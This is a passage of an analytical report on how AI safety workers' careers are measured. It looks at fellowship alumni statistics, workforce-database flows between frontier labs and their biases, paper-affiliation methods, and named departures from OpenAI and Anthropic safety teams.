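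Because the raw data contain personal information, Clay decides case by case who can have them. Anyone from outside the major AI safety organizations has to explain what they want the data for. This precaution is sensible even though the profiles are public, because a dataset that marks a named person as having left AI safety contains a judgement that the person never published and might dispute. Deleting the names would give little protection, since anyone who knew where one of the 12 IAPS fellows went next could probably find that fellow's row.

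The restriction also prevents most readers from checking Clay's coding. He could partly address this by publishing totals for each programme and sector, with the smallest groups merged. That would answer the question about frontier labs without exposing anyone's career history.

### What the programmes publish about their own alumni

ARENA runs a course in London of up to five weeks that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety, and it publishes unusually complete results. All 26 people who finished its eighth course in June 2026 filled in a survey on the last day, so there is no non-response bias. Six had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, all secured before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course or the shared office where it took place. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply and one was moving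 into a neighbouring field. ARENA calls this "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", which is a generous description because no one reported securing a job since the course began.

ARENA's earlier courses had similar results. Four of 33 participants had full-time safety roles at the end of the fourth course, in October 2024. After the fifth, eight had confirmed offers, most of which they already had when the course began. Four had confirmed offers at the end of the sixth. At the end of the seventh, in February 2026, four of 29 were in hiring processes and another 24 were applying or planning to. ARENA's categories changed between courses (the fifth course's offers included doctoral research, for instance), so these numbers can't be read as a trend.

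Participants' plans on the last day of a course don't show where they ended up working. ARENA could get a placement rate by asking the same people again a year later, since it already has a full list of them. At least one participant has done well. Liza Tennant, who took the fifth course, has returned to give talks as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

Other programmes report jobs without the details needed to interpret them. LASR Labs, where teams of three or four spend 13 weeks in London writing a research paper, advertises that 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the EU's AI Office and OpenAI. LASR Labs doesn't give the number of alumni or the date of the count, and it used the same percentage when recruiting for the previous programme. "Gone on to work" could also include someone who took a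 safety job and left after six months.

Astra is a five-month fellowship run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort are "now working full-time in AI safety roles", at employers that include Redwood Research, METR, three frontier labs and the British and American government institutes. A forum post announcing a later round, also titled *Astra Fellowship*, reports that 80% "landed" full-time roles after the programme. The first figure is a retention rate at an unstated date, and the second is a placement rate. Both could be true only if hardly anyone who landed a job has since left the field, or if others in the cohort have replaced them. Neither page gives the size of the cohort or a rate for later ones.

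Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts but gives no placement rate. It names some of their employers, including the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI and DeepMind, and says others have founded organizations or started doctorates. About 90% of applications for extensions in its most recent cohort succeeded, so a survey soon after the nine weeks would find many fellows still funded by Pivotal.

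ERA provides even less usable data. Its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people, about an eighth of its fellows at most, whom ERA picked because they work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Four are at government AI institutes and none is at a frontier lab, but that may only reflect whom ERA wanted to feature. The list is also out of date in places. It lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, while her profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

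A placement rate for all of ERA's alumni would be hard to interpret, because until 2024 its fellows also worked on biosecurity, nuclear security and extreme climate change. A former fellow who now works on pandemics is still in a field the fellowship covered. When ERA published some alumni's career stories in 2023, it said that they weren't meant as proof of its impact and that it might later publish an internal evaluation.

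SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It pairs people with mentors for three-month projects, more than 130 of them in spring 2026. Participants can keep a job or continue a degree, so many may not be looking for work when their project ends. In Clay's links, 13 people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS and five between SPAR and Apart Labs, which suggests that people often combine SPAR with full-time fellowships.

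| Programme | People counted | Time since the programme | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, eighth course | 26 | None (last day) | Six with full-time posts, all agreed beforehand |
| LASR Labs | Previous cohorts, size not given | Not given | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | First cohort, size not given | Not given | Over 80% in full-time AI safety roles |
| Pivotal | 129 | Varies | Some employers, no rate |
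| ERA | More than 200 | Varies | 27 selected alumni, no rate |

LASR Labs and Astra have the most comparable figures in the table, especially if Astra's figure means people who landed jobs. Even so, the ten-point gap between them may come from their definitions. LASR Labs includes security work and perhaps doctoral students, while Astra counts only full-time roles. In another invented example, if LASR Labs counted 54 of its 60 alumni and six of those were doctoral students, excluding the six would lower its rate to 80%. Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are safer to compare because he collected them in the same way for every programme. He didn't publish a breakdown of his 80% estimate by programme.

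### Fellows hired by Anthropic

Anthropic runs a fellowship in which people spend four months on safety research with mentors from the company. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety, which is about 70 people if those cohorts include nearly all of the 200.

This percentage measures something different from a placement rate at LASR Labs or Astra, because Anthropic both chooses the fellows and decides whether to hire them. The fellowship is partly a four-month job trial. If Anthropic doubled its hiring budget, the percentage would probably rise even if the training stayed the same.

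According to a job advert for Anthropic's economics and policy fellows, between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. The share hired may be lower, since some people turn offers down. The range probably reflects differences between cohorts, and the early ones were small. Anthropic planned for only 10 to 15 people in the first, so each offer would have raised that cohort's rate by seven to ten percentage points.

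Anthropic adds that it has supported many more fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations, but it doesn't say how many. The share working in AI safety at any organization could therefore be anything from a little above 35% to close to 100%, so the 35% isn't comparable to LASR Labs' 90%.

Some of Anthropic's hires may also appear in other programmes' results. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among its alumni's destinations. Astra's mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI take part through the fellowships their companies run with Constellation.

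## Workforce databases and paper affiliations: movement among frontier labs

If a fellow joins Anthropic and moves to OpenAI two years later, the fellowship is unlikely to report the second move. Commercial workforce databases record such moves for very large numbers of people, and they have produced the best-known figures on movement among frontier labs. Almost all of those figures describe engineers and researchers in general, and the databases can't identify which of them work on safety.

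### How a database turns profiles into flows

Revelio Labs, whose records Li and colleagues used, has published enough of its method to serve as an example. A hypothetical case is a research engineer who left DeepMind in March 2026 and then became a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic.

*Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes how Revelio Labs first collects online profiles and removes duplicates, so that a person with two profiles isn't counted twice. Revelio Labs then matches each employer to a company in its own list, using the company's name, stock ticker or website. This matching can create false moves or hide real ones. For example, if an engineer changed the employer on their profile from "Google" to "Google DeepMind" without changing jobs, careless matching would record a move.

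Revelio Labs groups job titles into standard roles and infers seniority from the title, the industry, the size of the company and other factors. "Member of technical staff" is harder to classify than "research engineer" because it could describe almost anyone who does research or engineering at a lab.

The start date on the profile gives the date of the move. People are often slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so Revelio Labs uses a model to estimate how many people have recently joined and left each employer, which makes its newest figures partly forecasts. Contracts can also delay the recorded date. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described reports that DeepMind bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while still paying them. If a researcher kept DeepMind on their profile during a twelve-month wait,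 a resignation in March 2026 would look like a move in March 2027.

The last step is to count one departure from DeepMind and one arrival at Anthropic. Because some people have no profile, Revelio gives more weight to the profiles it finds in groups that rarely have them. If an engineer in the US has a 90% chance of having a profile, each US engineer's profile counts as 1.1 people. If a nurse in Germany has a 25% chance, each German nurse's profile counts as four.

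Revelio's weights adjust for occupation and country, which isn't enough for AI safety. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a 2026 paper that uses Revelio's data, notes that online profiles over-represent younger people and larger, more established firms. A researcher at a nonprofit with 15 staff is therefore probably more likely to be missing than one at Google, and so is any move between the two. The weights don't correct for this because an American engineer gets the same weight at either employer.

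### Zeki's figures for 2026

The most recent comparison of the labs comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks scientists and engineers. Zeki gave the results to Fortune, which reported them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki followed 20,900 people at ten companies, including research scientists, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, but excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. It used public information, so it may have missed some people.

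Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join a company for each one who leaves. At DeepMind this fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, so DeepMind is still growing. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan's article doesn't break down the other 40%, though some of them founded start-ups. This group would also include anyone who joined a university, a government institute or an independent safety organization, so it is the most interesting one for studying AI safety careers.

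The fall from 12 to two may overstate the decline. Google merged its Brain research unit with DeepMind in April 2023, the same quarter as the higher figure. If Zeki counted Brain staff as arrivals when they changed the employer on their profiles, part of that figure reflects the merger. The later figure is based on incomplete data because Zeki compiled it in August 2026, before the third quarter had ended and before everyone who moved during it had updated their profiles.

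Zeki's figures don't support its finding that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. If two people join for each one who leaves, 100 departures remove about 19 specialists and 200 arrivals add about 31, a net gain of about 12. The number of specialists would fall only if there were fewer than about 1.2 joiners per leaver.

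Zeki sells this kind of information. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Bordoloi (2025) that the company helps large technology companies find and hire people, and that investors and governments use it too. Hurd said some of the world's top AI companies were customers, but that non-disclosure agreements prevented him from naming them, so readers can't tell whether any of the labs in the comparison pays Zeki.

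Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (April 2025) predicted that Google's concentration of talent would position it to dominate language models. Sixteen months later, Zeki was the source for an article about Google DeepMind losing that talent. Both could be fair readings of the data at the time, but they are a reason to give more weight to Zeki's counts than to its forecasts.

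### SignalFire's figures for 2025

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published earlier and more widely quoted figures. It used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each company's new employees who were still there at the end of their second year. That share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

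A company can't improve these rates just by hiring more people, but the rates are old. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year. At that pace it would multiply by 16 in three years, and people who had joined by early 2023 would make up at most 6% of the staff by early 2026. The two-point difference between Anthropic and DeepMind is also too small to mean much. If Anthropic's group had 200 people (a hypothetical number), the difference would be four people.

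The retention rates cover all employees, including many who do no research. SignalFire (2026) found that recruiting, human resources, finance and legal staff together made up about a sixth of the workforce at six labs. That report, published in June, does not update the retention rates for individual labs or the figures for moves between them. Its closest figure is an attrition rate of about 9% for engineers at twelve large technology companies.

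SignalFire also reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than Anthropic for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire didn't publish the number of people behind either figure.

SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in young technology companies. It uses Beacon, the database behind these reports, to find investments and to help the companies it has backed recruit. The reports advertise Beacon, and a firm that invests in start-ups has reason to welcome a story in which a young company out-recruits Google.

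### How growth and size distort the ratios

A company's arrivals per departure depend heavily on how fast it is growing. Suppose a firm with 100 people loses ten of them in a year and doubles in size. It must hire 110 people, ten to replace those who left and 100 to grow, so it has 11 arrivals per departure. If the same firm had stayed at 100 people, it would have hired only ten and had a ratio of one, even though its people were just as likely to leave.

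In general, if a firm grows by a share *g* of its starting headcount and loses a share *a*, then:

arrivals per departure = (*g* + *a*) ÷ *a* = 1 + *g* ÷ *a*

DeepMind's ratio fell from 12 to two, so *g* ÷ *a* fell from 11 to one. If it lost people at a steady 5% a year, its growth must have slowed from 55% to 5%. If it grew at a steady 27%, the average rate Zeki reports, its attrition must have risen from 2.5% to 27%. It's impossible to tell from the ratio alone whether hiring slowed or many more people left.

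The same formula gives a rough estimate of attrition at the other labs. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering headcount at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. With ratios of 22 and 5.7, those growth rates imply that Anthropic lost the equivalent of about 7% of its starting headcount in a year and OpenAI about 21%. If both had grown by only 27% with the same attrition, their ratios would have been 4.7 and 2.3. Most of the gap between Anthropic's 22 and DeepMind's two would disappear, though Anthropic would still be ahead.

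Those estimates are crude, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they fit SignalFire's retention rates fairly well. Keeping 80% of people for two years means losing about 11% a year, and keeping 67% means losing about 18%. Two companies with different methods thus agree that people leave OpenAI faster than Anthropic.

Estimates agree much less on the ratio of hires to departures. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) counted how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives the results by company.

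| Company | Zeki: arrivals per departure | SignalFire: hires per leaver, 2025 | SignalFire: retention after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (all of Google) | 78% |

Both companies rank Anthropic first, but Zeki's figure for it is eight times SignalFire's 2.68 hires per leaver. Part of the difference may be due to which employees they counted. SignalFire included people with standard engineering titles and left out those with ambiguous ones, which may have excluded many members of technical staff, whom Zeki included. This is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. To grow by 152% at SignalFire's ratio, Anthropic would have to lose people equal to 90% of its starting headcount in a year, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's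 own two-year retention rate of 80%. The 2.68 figure probably describes a slower-growing subset of staff or a different period, and it isn't safe to use until SignalFire explains its calculation.

Ratios of moves between two companies have a different weakness, which is that they don't adjust for company size. In an invented example, 24 engineers leave OpenAI for Anthropic and three go the other way, a ratio of eight to one. If OpenAI had 1,200 engineers and Anthropic had 400, then 2% of OpenAI's engineers moved and 0.75% of Anthropic's did, a per-head ratio of 2.7 to one. Both ratios are also fragile when few people move. One more engineer going to OpenAI would change the first to six to one and the second to two to one.

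It is unclear whether SignalFire adjusted its ratios for team size. Its phrase "8 times more likely" suggests that it did, but it explained the DeepMind ratio partly by DeepMind's larger team, which makes sense only if it compared raw counts. The movement towards Anthropic is believable either way, since Zeki found the same pattern among people leaving DeepMind a year later, but the strength of the preference is unknown.

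Even a ratio per head would partly reflect how much each lab was hiring. A lab that makes a quarter of the industry's job offers should receive about a quarter of the people leaving DeepMind, even if nobody prefers it. Anthropic's 25% share of those leavers would show a particular attraction only if its share of all hiring was clearly below 25%.

### False moves and hidden safety researchers

When few people change jobs, even a low rate of errors in profiles can greatly distort the count of moves. Suppose 3% of 1,000 researchers change employer in a year, and errors make another 2% appear to. The database then records 50 moves, and 20 of them (40%) never happened, even though the errors affect only 2% of the researchers.

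False moves can also make movement look less one-sided than it was. Suppose 25 of the 30 real moves were from nonprofits to labs and the other five went the other way, a ratio of five to one. If the 20 false moves split evenly between the two directions, the database will show 35 and 15, or 2.3 to one. The net flow to labs is still 20, so these errors change only the ratio. Errors mostly in one direction would distort both.

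Error rates this high occur in practice. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, a 2023 paper on American workers, examined apparent year-to-year changes of occupation among people who stayed with the same employer. It estimated that 45% of those changes were false in one large survey and 40% in another, mostly because coders had classified the same work differently. Using job descriptions to detect transfers out of a lab's safety team could produce similar errors.

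People also revise their job histories. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly copies of LinkedIn profiles from 2020 to 2026 and found that 19.7% of established American users had edited the title or description of a job they had already left. People were much more likely to change employers around the time of such an edit. The researchers estimate that profiles copied in 2026 overstate how common AI skills were in 2022 by around 30%, according to The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories*.

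Something similar could easily happen with safety. A machine-learning engineer who joins a safety nonprofit in 2025 has a good reason to mention safety when describing a 2021 job. An analyst reading the profile in 2026 would then record a newcomer as having moved within the field. Saved copies of old profiles, like those Bloom and colleagues used, would prevent that mistake.

The bigger obstacle is that most lab profiles don't show who works on safety. One member of technical staff may train larger models while another tests them for dangerous behaviour, and Zeki counts them together. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, 50 of them on safety, and 100 people leave in a year. If 15 of the leavers worked on safety, the lab has lost 30% of its safety staff and 9% of everyone else, but the published attrition rate is only 10%.

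The eight-to-one ratio has the same limitation. It presumably includes Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, but it doesn't show whether safety researchers favoured Anthropic more strongly than other engineers did. They might well have, given Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. To find out, an analyst would need a separate list of safety researchers to look up in the database.

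### Tracing careers through papers

Research papers can provide a list of researchers to track. Zeki took the 29 authors named on the paper for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and found that 13 had since left DeepMind, a retention rate of 55%. Anyone could do the same for the people named on a lab's safety papers, without interpreting job titles.

Papers can also supply the career history itself, because authors normally state where they work. The main example in AI, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), studied moves from universities to industry. It used 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic publications. It gave each author one affiliation per year, the one that appeared most often on their papers that year, or the one mentioned first if there was a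 tie. This rule was meant to avoid counting internships and short visits as moves.

Jurowetzki and colleagues then kept only researchers they could observe for at least five years and who were still publishing in 2015 or later. That left 60,701 people. Of these, 54,113 (89%) had been in academia throughout, 1,837 (3%) had been in industry throughout and 4,751 (8%) had started in academia and switched. The 8% covers careers of very different lengths, so it isn't an annual rate.

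A separate count of moves in both directions showed a growing net flow to industry, though a fair number of people went back. Industry drew most heavily on prestigious universities. A quarter of all moves by AI researchers from the top five institutions in one research ranking were into industry, and Google was the leading destination. Deep-learning researchers and those whose work had more impact were more likely to move to industry.

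The papers in the dataset appeared to have 1,165,913 different authors, which the study describes as implausibly high. Only 294,000 of them had more than one paper, and some of the rest were probably the same people under slightly different names. Counting one person as two can hide a move, and merging two people who share a name can show a move that never happened.

Their method would need changes before it could be used for AI safety. They sorted employers into industry and non-industry by looking for terms associated with universities and government agencies. METR, an independent organization, has no such term in its name and would probably have counted as industry, so a move from METR to OpenAI would not have been counted. The five-year minimum would also exclude most newcomers. Someone who published a first paper in 2023 couldn't appear in the results until 2027.

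A direct successor to the 2021 study is hard to find. The 2026 study of faculty mobility leaves out everyone who quits academia, and other recent work applies the method to different questions. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) ordered the papers of 157,470 authors by date to see who went abroad and who came back. It excluded anyone with fewer than ten publications, which would rule out a large share of researchers in a field as young as AI safety.

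*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, a 2026 study, tracks computer scientists' moves between subjects instead of employers, which is closer to what is needed for studying AI safety careers. It counts an author as having moved if their papers are mostly outside AI in one active year and mostly about AI in the next. The same rule could detect researchers who switch between safety and capabilities work without leaving a lab, which no employment database can do. It would require a good way to classify the papers, and Silva's comparison with an earlier scheme suggests that people would disagree about the results.

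Nobody appears to have published career histories of AI safety authors made this way, but some of the raw material exists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a 2026 study, extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and from individual authors. Its sources include Anthropic, DeepMind, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute. An analyst could look up everything else that each author in the collection has published. Using only the collection would be a mistake, since an author who moved to an organization outside it might seem to have left the field.

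Matching authors and employers would still take a lot of work. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, a 2025 study, found many errors in how OpenAlex, a large free database of publications, groups papers by author. The study accepted only matches confirmed through ORCID, a system of researcher identifiers. Employers are often missing as well. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) couldn't resolve the affiliations of 9,720 (29%) of its 33,061 AI preprints from 2024. Most of these seemed to come from universities or university-company collaborations, so dropping them would overstate industry's share.

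Even perfect matching would miss everyone who doesn't publish, including many engineers, people who test models confidentially for governments, and researchers whose employers keep their results private. Research posted only on a forum or a company's website may not be in the databases either. A researcher who stops publishing after joining a lab looks the same in the data as one who has left research.

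The 2025 study *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that companies released fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI.

Stricter publication rules at labs can make paper affiliations show a net flow of researchers out of labs when the true net flow is zero. Suppose 100 researchers move from nonprofits to labs and 100 move from labs to nonprofits. A move shows up only if the person publishes both before and after it. Say 80% of researchers publish while at a nonprofit, and the share who publish while at a lab drops from 60% to 30% around the time of the moves. Researchers who left labs had worked there under the old rules, so 48 of their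 moves are visible (60% × 80%). Those who joined labs came under the new rules, so only 24 of their moves are visible (80% × 30%). The papers would show twice as many people leaving labs as joining them. An analyst could correct this by checking LinkedIn or staff pages for every author who seems to have stopped publishing.

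## Recorded departures from lab safety teams

Workforce databases can't show which of a lab's departing employees worked on safety, but journalists usually report this, and many researchers who resign say so themselves. Lists of named departures are therefore the most specific evidence about who leaves lab safety teams. They are also very selective, because they include only departures that somebody found interesting.

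### The group that left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021

The first large group left OpenAI between late 2020 and early 2021, and many of its members founded or joined Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024) reports in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that two of Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI executives who thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

Around 2022, an outside observer used LinkedIn profiles and other public information to compile an informal list of 13 people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, one of whom had only been a consultant at OpenAI. The list includes Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research; Daniela Amodei, who oversaw its safety and policy teams; Chris Olah, who led research on the inner workings of models; and Jack Clark, the policy director.

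None of the 13 belonged to the Reflection team, the main group working on alignment at OpenAI apart from Olah's. The team had seven members at the end of 2020. When the observer wrote, its leader had left, but four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic.

The number of safety researchers who moved to Anthropic is therefore zero if only the Reflection team counts, and about three if Olah, Dario Amodei (who had led safety teams before his promotion) and Tom Henighan of the technical safety staff also count. Counting all 13 would include Tom Brown, who did capabilities work as the engineering lead for GPT-3. The result depends just as much on the starting list. Someone else started with people who had left OpenAI, instead of one team's members, and found that about 90% of them had gone to Anthropic.

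The observer warned readers not to rely heavily on the tally. LinkedIn is a poor guide to what someone contributed, and the tally covered departures more thoroughly than hires. The lack of corrections from OpenAI didn't show that the tally was right, because staff often can't discuss personnel matters in public. The observer didn't know why anyone had left.

The tally mentions Jan Leike, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, whom OpenAI hired after the split. All three had left by the end of 2024.

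### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known estimate of how many safety staff the company lost that year. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16, just over half, remained by late August. He didn't think the departures were coordinated and described people "individually giving up".

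Kokotajlo did not explain how he got his figures. He had left four months earlier but still had friends on the safety staff, so the figures presumably came from his memory and from them. Goldman names ten other people who had left, including Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's "superalignment" team. Counting Kokotajlo, 11 of the roughly 14 departures in his estimate are named, which is good support for an estimate from memory.

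Both numbers are rounded. If "about 30" means 27 to 33 and "about 16" means 14 to 18, the safety staff lost 33% to 58% of its members in at most eight months. Even 33% is high, because SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI as a whole took two years to lose that share of its new employees.

OpenAI didn't comment at first, but a day later a spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the figures. If Kokotajlo's count were far too low, OpenAI might have corrected it, but companies often decline to discuss staffing, so the lack of a correction isn't strong evidence that the count is right.

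Kokotajlo's figures show how many of the original 30 stayed. They don't give the size of the safety staff in August 2024, because he didn't mention new hires. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams after OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and were allowed to continue similar projects, but it isn't clear whether all of them are among the 16. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, though the names in the article make it unlikely that he exaggerated much.

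### Later departures and dismissals

More of OpenAI's safety staff left that autumn. Miles Brundage, who worked on the company's readiness for AGI, left in October, and Lilian Weng, who led safety work, followed in November. In January 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left too, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she led research on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) described her move as part of a continuing flow of alignment researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic. Within weeks, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic, where he had worked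 on AGI safety, to become OpenAI's head of preparedness (Noqta, *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness*, 2026).

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counts at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, and concludes that key people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns. Of the four, that conclusion fits only Mrinank Sharma well. He was a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, and he warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig was a research scientist who objected to advertising in ChatGPT, and the other two were xAI co-founders who posted friendly farewells.

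Tech Brew also mentions two events at OpenAI that attracted less attention. The company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January over an allegation of discrimination that she denies. It dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam left the company in July.

In the autumn, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). At about the same time, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

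OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests, and their joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

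Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information was involved, as Achiam pointed out after the news broke, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he thought OpenAI had to explain what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

Whoever is right, the three dismissals should be counted separately from resignations. Both are moves out of a lab, but a dismissal isn't evidence of where the researcher would have chosen to work.

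### Where the leavers went

Press reports and other public accounts name at least 24 people who left safety jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic between the start of 2024 and October 2026. The table gives the first new employer or organization reported for each person. It leaves out Hitzig and the xAI founders but includes Achiam, even though he had already changed roles.

| Destination | People | Names |
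|---|---|---|
| Another frontier lab | 4 | Leike, John Schulman and Vallone (to Anthropic); Scandinaro (to OpenAI) |
| New AI company | 2 | Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence); Weng (Thinking Machines) |
| Independent organization | 2 | Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project); Brundage (AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies) |
| Government | 0 | – |
| Outside the field | 1 | Sharma, who planned to study poetry |
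| Unknown from the coverage | 15 | Ngo, Adler, Beiermeister, Achiam, Robinson, Korbak, Wang, Balesni and seven of the people Goldman names |

The table's zero for government omits at least one move. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the UK AI Security Institute, but she is excluded because the table includes only moves with a known date.

According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), Jacob Silverman claimed in The New York Times in February 2026 that most departing safety researchers move to competing labs instead of leaving the industry, and called their resignation letters "de facto cover letters". The Intelligibberish article, published on a small website critical of AI companies, calls the criticism fair but gives no count of where departing researchers went, and no published count seems to exist.

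The table can't settle whether Silverman was right that most went to competing labs. Of the 24 people listed, 19 had left by the time he wrote, so a majority would be ten. Four of the 19 had joined another frontier lab, or six if Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines count as competing labs. Another ten have unknown destinations, so the share who went to competing labs could be anywhere from 21% to 74% on the narrow definition, and from 32% to 84% on the wide one.

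Seven of those ten unknowns come from Goldman's article. If all seven joined other labs, Silverman's claim holds on either definition, with 11 or 13 of the 19. Looking up those seven people on LinkedIn would probably be enough to test the claim for this group, which includes only people whose departures made the news.

The named moves between OpenAI and Anthropic are also too few to give a meaningful ratio. Three people went from OpenAI to Anthropic and one went the other way. Brandom's description of a steady flow to Anthropic is believable, since SignalFire and Zeki found that engineers and researchers in general also favoured the company. Nobody has published how many safety researchers were part of that flow.

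### Who gets onto the lists

Of the 24 people in the table, 22 left OpenAI, two left Anthropic and none left Google DeepMind. DeepMind probably did lose some safety researchers over the almost three years covered, since Zeki found many of its technical staff leaving for rivals. The table probably shows so few departures from other labs because journalists follow public criticism, most of which has been aimed at OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) noted when reporting on an Anthropic researcher who was an exception.

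Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Sharma's letter had a little over a million by late February. Coxon was much better known as a result, but he isn't in the table because he worked on pretraining, at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. A list based on news coverage could easily count him as a departing safety researcher, although he was a capabilities researcher who had become worried about safety.

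Some lists of departures deliberately include only critics, so they can't show how many leavers are critics. For example, Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, presents Coxon and nine other people who resigned and warned about AI. Being worried also doesn't mean that someone will leave. Fortune reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had written.

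Senior people are also over-represented, which can distort the recorded share of researchers going to each destination. Suppose 15 safety researchers leave a lab, and three senior ones found their own organizations while 12 junior ones join other labs. If the press reports all three senior departures but only two of the junior ones, 40% of the reported departures are to other labs, when the true figure is 80%. The bias could run the other way if rival labs announce their best-known recruits and nobody notices junior staff going to nonprofits.

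Hires are much less likely to make the news than departures, unless the job is as prominent as Scandinaro's. News coverage could therefore make a growing safety team appear to be shrinking. For example, a hypothetical team of 50 that loses 10 people and hires 20 grows to 60, but the papers may carry ten stories about people leaving and one about someone joining. The 22 departures from OpenAI also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody publishes the size of its safety staff over the period.

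Transfers inside a company rarely appear in these lists. When OpenAI dissolved the Mission Alignment team, it reassigned all seven members, according to Intelligibberish, but it is unclear how many still worked on safety afterwards.

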